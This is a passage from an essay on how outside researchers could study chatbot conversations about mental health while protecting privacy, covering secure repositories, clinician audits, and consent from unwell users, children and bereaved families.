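| Clio | Cluster descriptions and counts | The company and its models | Small groups; changes over months |
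| Urania | Summaries with added noise | The company | Most less common topics, at strong settings |
| Message templates | Rewritten user messages | The company that selects them | Real replies; how common the messages are |
| Secure repository | Conversations, but only to the repository | Its operator and approved researchers | Checks by anyone without approval |

Demands for outside research are growing. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, June 2026) attributes the lack of knowledge largely to the companies' "intentional opacity". The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on October 19 and 20. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to NPR's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026). The coalition then announced a shared agenda for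 research and policy in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a coalition partner, said that "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage" (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). If she is right, the companies need outside clinicians to interpret their data as well as to check it.

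### Consent and the case for confidentiality

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. If users thought strangers might read their messages, some would stop writing about suicidal thoughts, and a few of them might have no other outlet. A leak also couldn't be undone. Companies have self-interested reasons for secrecy too. Tamkin and colleagues mention that usage data can reveal information to competitors, and the same data could help the people suing OpenAI.

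Much of this conflict disappears if findings can be checked without publishing the transcripts. Clinicians bound by confidentiality could audit a company's labels inside a secure repository and publish only the error rate. Some privacy would still be lost, but far less than if the transcripts were released, and the public would get an error rate measured independently of the company.

Even this limited access raises the question of consent. A man who believes he has discovered a new physics may gladly share his chats so the world can see the discovery, then be ashamed of them months later. Researchers could ask him again once he has recovered and delete his logs if he refuses, which is possible while the logs are in a repository but not after they are published. Researchers shouldn't exclude everyone who is unwell, because the evidence would then omit people who never recover, and exclusion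 would treat a diagnosis as proof that someone can't make decisions.

Asking parents for permission to study a child's chats could reveal what the child wanted to keep private. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students, said that they used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", according to SmarterArticles. An anonymous survey like his keeps those reasons from parents, but it can't show what the chatbot wrote.

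When a user has died, the family usually decides whether to share the chat log. One of the 19 Stanford participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have provided that log. Relatives often have good reasons to share, such as preventing another death. But they may disagree with each other, they may be suing the company, and the messages may contain complaints about them or secrets the user kept from them. An ethics board could have someone outside the family read the log first and remove passages unrelated to the chatbot's behavior. The company might then object that the missing passages change how the rest should be read, as OpenAI did over the excerpts from Adam Raine's chats. Keeping the complete log in a repository would let an independent expert test that objection without the removed passages being published.
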